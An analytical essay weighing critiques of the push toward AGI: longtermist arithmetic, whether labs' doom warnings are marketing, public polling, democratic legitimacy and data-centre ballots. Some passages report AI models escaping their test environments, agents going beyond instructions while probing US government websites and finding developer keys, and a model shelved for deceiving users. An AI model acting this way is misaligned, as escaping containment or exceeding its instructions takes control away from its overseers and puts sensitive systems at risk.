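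Bostrom also noted that speed matters much more if only people who already exist count, because about 60 million people die every year and some of them might have lived much longer if advanced technology had arrived in time. Critics of longtermism seldom mention this. Rejecting Bostrom's concern for future people removes one of the strongest reasons to slow down, and Andreessen's case for haste rests largely on helping people who are sick and hungry today.

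Torres fears that the arithmetic could also justify atrocities. Bostrom has since estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If so, an action that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, almost any atrocity would be worth committing to achieve that reduction. Globaia quotes Bostrom's remark that a catastrophe from which humanity recovered could be a "giant massacre for man" but a "small misstep for mankind".

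Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements regard such conclusions as paradoxes and work on ways to avoid them. People who worry about AI do not usually rely on tiny probabilities either, because they think the danger is large and close. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be about 80 million, which is serious even without counting digital minds. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Brennan is largely right about this, and the critics would do better to argue about how likely such a catastrophe is.

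Yet at least one powerful person accepted extreme conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is about one in 840. He was later convicted of a huge fraud involving his customers' money, which effective altruists condemned. The interview shows that someone could hold these views sincerely while financing an AI company, but it doesn't prove that his philosophy caused the fraud.

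In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on threats to humanity's survival. Both had worked at institutes that do this research, and they wanted it to continue. The approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total happiness, so adding happy people always counts in an outcome's favour. Few people hold all three views, yet Cremer and Kemp found them built into the field's basic definitions. They recommended studying extinction separately from any theory about the ideal future and involving many more people in deciding which risks to take.

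Bostrom's definition of "existential risk" covers extinction and also anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching its technological potential. If the world's people voted to cure diseases and end poverty but never build superintelligence or settle space, and their descendants lived contentedly for a million years, most people would call that a success. Under Bostrom's definition, it could count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a war that killed everyone.

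This is a better moral objection than the one about eugenics, because it concerns what influential people believe now, regardless of where those beliefs came from. Based on this objection, the public can ask any lab that promises to protect humanity's future whether a future without superintelligence would count as protected.

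## Do predictions of paradise and extinction serve the companies that make them?

The leaders of AI companies predict that AGI could end most disease and that it could kill everyone. Some critics think both predictions help the companies now, whether or not they come true, because investors, officials and voters act on what they expect. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He and others argue that such predictions attract investment, make AGI seem inevitable, cast its builders as the only people who can keep it safe, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

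### Money

Predictions of AGI help companies raise money because a large enough possible payoff can justify almost any valuation. If investors think a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion, they can value it at $500 billion today even if it is losing money. Some people thought OpenAI was worth roughly that much when O'Sullivan wrote his essay. One bad year does little to refute the investors' estimate, because the company could still succeed later.

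Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the vagueness of AGI protects investment in it. A company developing a new insulin has failed if the drug does not control blood sugar, but a company developing AGI can promise one investor an automated scientist and another an automated office, and change its plans if either disappoints. The AI Now Institute recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and new military abilities but failed to meet its own goals.

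The comparison has limits, because today's labs have products that people pay for. According to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), the claim that AGI was close was a major part of SpaceX's pitch when it went public in June 2026. But SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so it is hard to tell how much of its value of more than $2 trillion depends on AGI.

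### Inevitability

AI Now argues that talk of AGI gives the subject a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing, because it suggests that if one company does not build AGI, another will. Bender and Hanna, in Tech Policy Press, say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The US House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

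O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been predicting human-level AI within about twenty years since the middle of the last century. He thinks the moving date helps the companies because it is close enough to justify immediate investment and far enough away to put off any reckoning. This criticism fits Shane Legg less well than some other forecasters. In 2011 he estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he was still giving that date in 2023. Anyone will be able to check what machines can do by then, even if people disagree about whether to call it AGI.

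"If we stop, somebody else will build it" can be true of each company but false of all of them together. Suppose only three companies are able to build AGI, each in five years. If one stops, the other two can still build it on time, so each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would not prevent or delay AGI, even though nobody would build it if all three stopped. O'Sullivan is therefore right that building AGI is a choice, but the companies would have to make that choice jointly, or a government would have to make it for them.

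By September 2026 some executives were talking the same way. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting. Amodei and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. This fits poorly with the theory that the industry wants everyone to think AGI is unstoppable, since people rarely propose stopping something they want others to see as inevitable.

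### The builders as guardians

O'Sullivan thinks executives who warn about AGI while racing to build it have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". They argue that AGI is so dangerous that somebody responsible has to build it first, and that this person will need a great deal of money and freedom to act. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers people a digital identity for the age of AI. Altman is thus selling a remedy for a problem that his main company is helping to create. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar case to investors in October 2026, when it presented its share offering as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI.

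This argument combines the claim that AGI is dangerous with the claim that a particular company is the safest one to build it. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. If anything, the more dangerous a technology is, the more carefully people should examine anyone who offers to manage it.

O'Sullivan's best evidence against the guardians is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board doubted his candour, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". That is too simple, because some employees may have been loyal to Altman or distrusted the board. But the episode did show that the board, whose job was to restrain the chief executive, could not do so.

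His account fits regulation less well. He says the guardians' role requires "minimal regulation", but warning people that a product may kill them is more likely to invite regulation than prevent it. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A company might still welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, so whether a proposal is self-serving depends on the specific rules.

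### Is it a religion?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He argued that both groups felt trapped in a flawed world, expected a perfect one to replace it soon, and believed people would enter it in new and better bodies. For the futurists, the new body would be a machine or a computer simulation. Geraci also thought these promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

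Critics still compare the pursuit of AGI to religion. Bender and Hanna write of a "robot god" that will either rescue humanity or wipe it out, and mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. Maréchal calls the movement a cult. O'Sullivan likens the Rationalists' writing about superintelligence to medieval theology. He considers it brilliant but cut off from how engineers built AI, though he grants that it clarified questions about control that were useful later.

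The comparison helps explain why the same small circle produced both the optimists and those who predict extinction. Both groups expect a single event to change everything but disagree about whether it will be good. The comparison may also explain why believers stay committed when a predicted date passes without the event.

The form of a prediction does not show whether the event will happen. An astronomer who warned of an asteroid would also be predicting a day of destruction from signs that few people can read, but others would believe the warning because they could check the orbit. Some claims about AI can be checked in this way, such as the claim that a model can get out of its test environment, which OpenAI's models did in 2026. Nobody can yet check Kurzweil's prediction, quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves, that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful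 than all human intelligence today.

The comparison to a cult also weakens the idea that the predictions are only marketing, because cult members believe what they say, while a salesman need not. Maréchal admits having struggled until 2025 to accept that powerful people meant such things, and now thinks their sincerity makes them more dangerous. The two explanations are compatible, since sincere people can also profit from their beliefs, but accusing an executive of lying requires different evidence from accusing the same executive of fanaticism.

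### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Sullivan gives examples of what he thinks this talk hides. Amazon uses handheld devices to direct where its warehouse workers walk and to track how long they spend in the bathroom. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out.

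The suspicion returned in September 2026, when several chief executives warned of disaster within days of one another. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks it does not matter whether they meant it. The warnings were convenient because they came just as people of all political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the timing can also count against this argument, because industry leaders had been warning of extinction since at least 2023 without preventing broad opposition to data centres.

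The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were all from the United States except for 1,500 from Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

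If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should worry less about immediate harms than the control group does. The table shows how much the extinction stories changed the ratings. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, repeated the main questions from the first two.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
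| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would be expected to look significant by chance even if the stories had no effect. The only result that supports the distraction claim, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger experiment. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

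This is good evidence that reading a few alarming stories does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

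Her caution is justified, because the participants did not have to choose. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to decide how to divide them. Funders also have limited budgets, and newspapers have limited front-page space. The experiments also measured people's views just after they had read five items, not after years of such coverage.

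O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is suggestive but mixed. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large future models. However, President Trump had revoked the order by the time O'Sullivan wrote, and the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms as well as future ones. A better test would be to count hearings, laws and research grants over several years and see whether those about present harms fell as those about extinction rose.

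If companies do want a distraction, extinction may be a poor choice. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health. They advise campaigners to talk less about extinction because they want the public to press for stricter rules. This gives the critics some support, since campaigners who talk mainly about extinction may be wasting a chance to win them.

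### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics such as Doctorow suspect that the industry warns about its products to make them seem powerful or to win protection from the government. Actions that a cynic would be less likely to take are better evidence of sincerity than the warnings themselves, because a frightened executive and a cynical one might use the same words.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If both kinds of company would issue warnings, a warning leaves the probability that the company is sincere at 50%. But suppose a sincere company would have a 60% chance of halting its training after a serious incident, and a cynical company a 20% chance. If the company halts, the observer should think it 75% likely to be sincere (60 / (60 + 20)).

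OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused work in the summer and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

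The second halt came in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education they found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again. The same month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

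A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that the companies are sincere. The September halt was over by 1 October. Both halts followed embarrassing incidents, at a time when lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, so it may have had less to lose than usual by slowing development. An ordinary company might also decline to sell a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, because such a model is a bad product.

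These explanations weaken the halts as evidence of sincerity, but the halts are still some evidence. Shelving a leading model while rivals are selling theirs is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have published another essay about safety instead. If the aim was to frighten the government into protecting the industry, the halts had not achieved it by late September, when President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

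*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Unnamed sources gain no publicity from such a story, and it appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when bad news could have cost any employee who owned shares.

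But several employees also feared that their executives would choose profit over safety. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that people close to the models are frightened, and much weaker evidence that the executives are. In reply to Mills, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Some people who warn of the dangers have little or nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Gubrud was warning of an arms race in 1997, before any of today's frontier labs existed. Marketing cannot explain their warnings, though all three could be mistaken.

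In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and he faults journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. He has a point, because knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how armies, governments or markets would respond to it. His claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else is less convincing, because some of the people telling that story want the industry to shut down.

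### What the share sales show

Anthropic's share offering is the sceptics' most striking evidence. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's earlier prospectus. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

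The warnings clearly did not put investors off, but they may not have attracted them either. Companies have a legal duty to disclose the risks they know of. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and shareholders might have sued if the prospectus had ignored the subject. Lennard observes that AI shares fell in September during the wave of warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not work as advertising.

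Anthropic has also given up business on principle. Nolan reports that it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. This suggests Anthropic will accept losses for some of its values, though it is little evidence of whether its leaders fear extinction.

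Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities might advance faster than it could develop safeguards. This supports the more modest suspicion that executives under pressure to compete could fully believe their warnings and still release a model too soon.

### When should a motive lower trust?

A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about fires, but fires are a real danger. Dismissing its warnings because it profits from them would be a version of the genetic fallacy. It would be the same mistake to dismiss the arguments of critics such as Bender and Hanna because they recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their essay.

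A speaker's motives, like the origins of an idea, matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word. The labs run most of the tests on their unreleased models and choose which results to publish, so the public has to rely partly on their honesty. It makes sense to ask whether a lab would have made the same claim if the claim were false.

A company that is raising money would probably promise cures for most diseases anyway, so the promise adds little to the scientific arguments for it. A lab's warnings of extinction deserve somewhat more weight because, although it has reasons to give them, it also has reasons to keep quiet, since they may bring regulation, lawsuits and resignations. Hinton's warnings deserve still more weight because he gave up a job to make them. A lab's claim to be the right one to build AGI is the least credible, because every lab has a reason to say this about itself,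 outsiders cannot easily check it, and some of the employees best placed to judge are no longer sure it is true.

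## Who decides whether AGI is built, and who gains?

Critics who call the pursuit of AGI elitist often object that a few executives, funders and researchers are imposing a risk and a transformation on everyone, and that a few people will collect most of the gains while others bear the burdens. This political objection does not depend on whether AI's builders rank people by intelligence. It can apply even to a lab that is honest about its motives and careful in its work, since such a lab may still have no right to build AGI on everyone else's behalf.

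### The argument from legitimacy

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They take AGI to mean a machine that can match at least the median person on every mental task. Such a machine could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. In a democracy people govern together as equals, at least through their representatives, so they should decide whether to make a change that large. At present "a few people at very few companies" are deciding, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic".

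Most of the debate about AI law concerns guardrails, meaning rules that reduce harm while companies keep building. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether to build AGI. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose. But cloning was easier to give up, because hardly anyone stood to earn billions from it.

The word "self-evidently" is too strong. People in a democracy may usually do whatever the law does not forbid, and a company can open a factory without asking voters. A lab can reasonably treat the legislature's silence as permission when a risk is small or familiar. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but legislatures wrote the rules of the road, and most pedestrians also benefit from traffic. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, a figure that included misuse of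 AI, conflict and social breakdown. A company whose chief executive believes such a figure can hardly treat silence as permission. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion has less reason to demand a vote over the risk of catastrophe, but still has some reason to want one, since the labs promise to transform everyone's life even if all goes well.

Lazar and Pascal think AGI could end democracy even if people voted to build it and no machine rebelled. A machine better than most people at every mental task would also be better at governing, from running a school to administering an election. People would have good reasons to hand it one task after another, then let it choose the tasks, and finally let it set their priorities.

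Research on automation supports part of this. Engineers have known since at least the 1980s that people supervise automatic systems badly, partly because operators lose the skill to take over a job they rarely do. A defender could answer that parliaments already delegate decisions, such as setting interest rates, and can take the power back. But that works only while enough people understand interest rates to notice when the central bank has set them wrong.

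In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, an overview of his research group's work, Lazar says democratic institutions are already sliding into crises that reinforce one another. He also allows that AI may be "our best hope" of escaping them. If so, not building AGI has political risks too.

### A small network with wide influence

Besides executives, other unelected people shape these decisions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people who worry about catastrophic AI came to influence companies, universities and governments. They call these people an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

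Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, and decides on a career reducing AI risks. The student then joins a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers shared on the same forums. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund supported many of its organisations and projects. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

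A closed community can overlook its own mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Still, Ahmed and colleagues describe the community and how its ideas spread, not how much those ideas changed any lab's decisions. Some members want AGI banned, so the community may have slowed the labs as well as inspired them.

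Governments need a community of experts on every technical subject. Climate scientists, like the AI safety community, share methods, journals and many values, and governments are right to listen to them. But parliaments decide how far to cut emissions. The democratic objection to the AI safety community applies most strongly when its members take jobs at AI labs and decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else.

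### What people tell pollsters

No country has held a vote on AGI, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

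Other pollsters found similar majorities earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from a January Fox News survey.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
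| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pew's share for "too fast" was about the same as in the other two polls, even though 16% of its respondents were "not sure" and smaller shares chose "about right" and "too slow". This suggests that the worry about speed is fairly firm. But none of the three polls asked about AGI, and people might think AI is moving too fast because they worry about fake videos, their children's homework or their electricity bills.

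In September, Quinnipiac University asked American adults a question closer to the subject: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also asked what worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

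Other answers in the same poll relate more directly to who should decide. About 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% put innovation first.

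But most Americans did not want to halt development. Only 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) drew the same conclusion from a separate poll that month. Campaigners therefore go beyond the evidence if they cite the 73% as support for a ban, as do executives if they cite the 30% as support for carrying on as before.

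The wording of a question can also change how enthusiastic people seem. Roser compared five surveys with random samples. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good. More people were negative than positive in all five.

Opinion is different in other parts of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI products and more likely to think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports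 that people in Southeast Asia are also the most inclined to trust their own governments to regulate AI.

A critic who says that "the public" opposes AGI relies too heavily on American polls, since AGI would affect people in Jakarta as much as people in Ohio. A company that cites Asian enthusiasm as evidence of support for AGI also misreads the polling, because Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI. Someone can like a translation app without wanting a machine that can do every translator's job.

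### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on whether to limit the data centres that AI depends on. Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local ballot contests that Bonatesta (2026) counts in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require reviews of certain developments, including data centres. Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some of the questions were only advisory.

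The voters' reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity, noise and the land the buildings take up. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been campaigning on the same issues for years.

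These votes are therefore weak evidence of what Americans think of AGI. Whatever their views on AGI, residents could oppose a data centre because of its noise or support it because its taxes would pay for a school. Many data centres also run online shops and video streaming. The towns were not a random sample either, since a question about data centres is most likely to reach the ballot where people already object to them.

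The results are better evidence that people will take part in decisions about AI when they can. But a town can decide only whether a data centre is built there. If forty towns refuse, the company can build in another, and the people who refused will still be affected by the AI it trains.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive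 tasks, so a lab could build human-level AGI without breaking the proposed ban.

The statement requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, in line with Lazar and Pascal's view. Even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe, people might not want to live in a world where machines did all the important work, and the statement would give them the right to refuse it.

Both conditions are vague. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. It is also unclear how they could become confident about a machine nobody was allowed to build. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by requiring tests on animals and then on a few volunteers, and researchers could likewise test methods of control on weaker systems. Those tests would not help much if the danger appeared only when a system became far more capable than its overseers.

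Public buy-in is no easier to measure. If 65% of people in Asia and 35% of people in North America supported building superintelligence, someone would have to decide whether to average the two, count countries or let each region refuse. The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, taken shortly before it published the statement, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That is more than double Quinnipiac's 30%. The institute's figure combines people who would wait with people who would never build it, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered slowing down as an alternative. A government that wanted to lift or keep the ban could probably choose a poll question that produced support for its position.

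### Has the public already agreed?

Defenders of the labs point out that nobody voted on electricity, the car or the internet. People took up those technologies over decades, and legislatures could change the rules as problems appeared. Ordinary lawmaking can keep up with AI too if it spreads just as slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue it will, but the comparison is a poor one if AGI would arrive quickly or be hard to reverse, as several of its builders expect.

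Voters have also sometimes decided directly whether to use a technology. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. A little over 50% voted against, and the plant never opened. The vote shows that a public can refuse a technology even after somebody has paid for it. But a national decision has limited reach, and neighbouring countries went on running reactors near the Austrian border.

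Another reply is that people have accepted AI by using it. More than a billion people now use it, most of them by choice. This is strong evidence that they find the products useful, and any government that banned the existing models would take away something its citizens value.

People's use of chatbots is weak evidence that they agree to AGI. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve a job application is accepting that chatbot as it is now. The company may spend her subscription on building a very different successor, and she cannot pay for the chatbot alone. If she cancels, the company will build the successor anyway. She also cannot consent on behalf of her neighbour, who has never used AI and could lose his job to it.

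Surveys suggest that using AI and being enthusiastic about it do not necessarily go together. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more Americans were using chatbots, while opinions of AI and the speed of its progress leaned negative, even among younger adults. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. These are averages, so the people who use AI and the people who fear it may not be the same, but the findings still make it hard to treat widespread use as approval of where AI is going.

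Some companies publish models that anyone can download, adapt and run without the developer's permission. This gives many more people access to AI, but no say in whether to build the model, which the developer has already decided. It can also limit later decisions, because neither the company nor a parliament can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought public input on AI. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the result. Participants could vote for a more impartial chatbot, but not for Anthropic to stop developing AI. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting people's views. Lazar and Pascal say such work has brought noteworthy improvements, but they argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control",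 because the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

Elected governments can legislate on AGI, which is the best reply to the claim that the companies have made a decision nobody else could make. Lawmakers have heard warnings about AGI for years, and if they know what the labs are doing and let them continue, they have given a kind of permission. They can also resist the industry, as the US Senate did in 2025 when it struck out a proposed ban on state AI laws.

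If 86% of Americans want compulsory safety standards for AI, Congress's failure to pass them is poor evidence of public consent. The industry's leaders spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. Voters also lack a party they clearly trust on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

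### Who would decide on a ban?

A ban would also put a few people in charge of a decision that affects everyone. Somebody would have to define superintelligence, inspect data centres, punish violations and judge when the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. If superintelligence could cure a disease, patients who died of that disease during the ban might have as much reason to complain that nobody consulted them as anyone does now.

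The usual view is that people who want to impose a new danger should have to ask permission, not people who want to be left alone. This puts the burden on the labs, which seems fair when the danger includes everyone's death. The argument is weaker when the danger is the loss of jobs or customs, because governments often let one group's invention disrupt another's livelihood.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI development but agreed little on who should regulate it. In a January 2026 Fox News survey, only 36% of respondents were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

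Enforcement could also threaten freedom. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. It warns that AGI could upset this balance in either direction, by giving governments new means of surveillance or by making them seem useless in comparison. Enforcing a ban poses a similar problem. Inspectors who visited only the largest data centres would intrude on few people, since such sites are expensive and hard to hide. But if researchers found ways to train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people or stop enforcing the ban. A national ban would also leave rivals abroad free to continue.

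The labs should still seek permission, but these difficulties mean that supporters of a ban need to say what institution could run it, who would appoint its members, and how the public could remove them.

### Who pays for the data centres?

Complaints about who gains from AGI and who bears the burdens start with burdens people can already see. In one poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern as AI improves, while 21% named lost jobs. The poll measures worry, and the evidence about actual electricity bills is mixed.

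A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre raises demand by a quarter and the existing lines can carry it, the same $100 million is spread over more electricity and the price falls to eight cents. If the grid needs another $50 million a year for new lines and power stations, the price rises to twelve cents.

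Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. Ageing equipment, storms and wildfires explained much of the increase in bills elsewhere. The growth of AI therefore often coincided with higher bills in that period without causing them.

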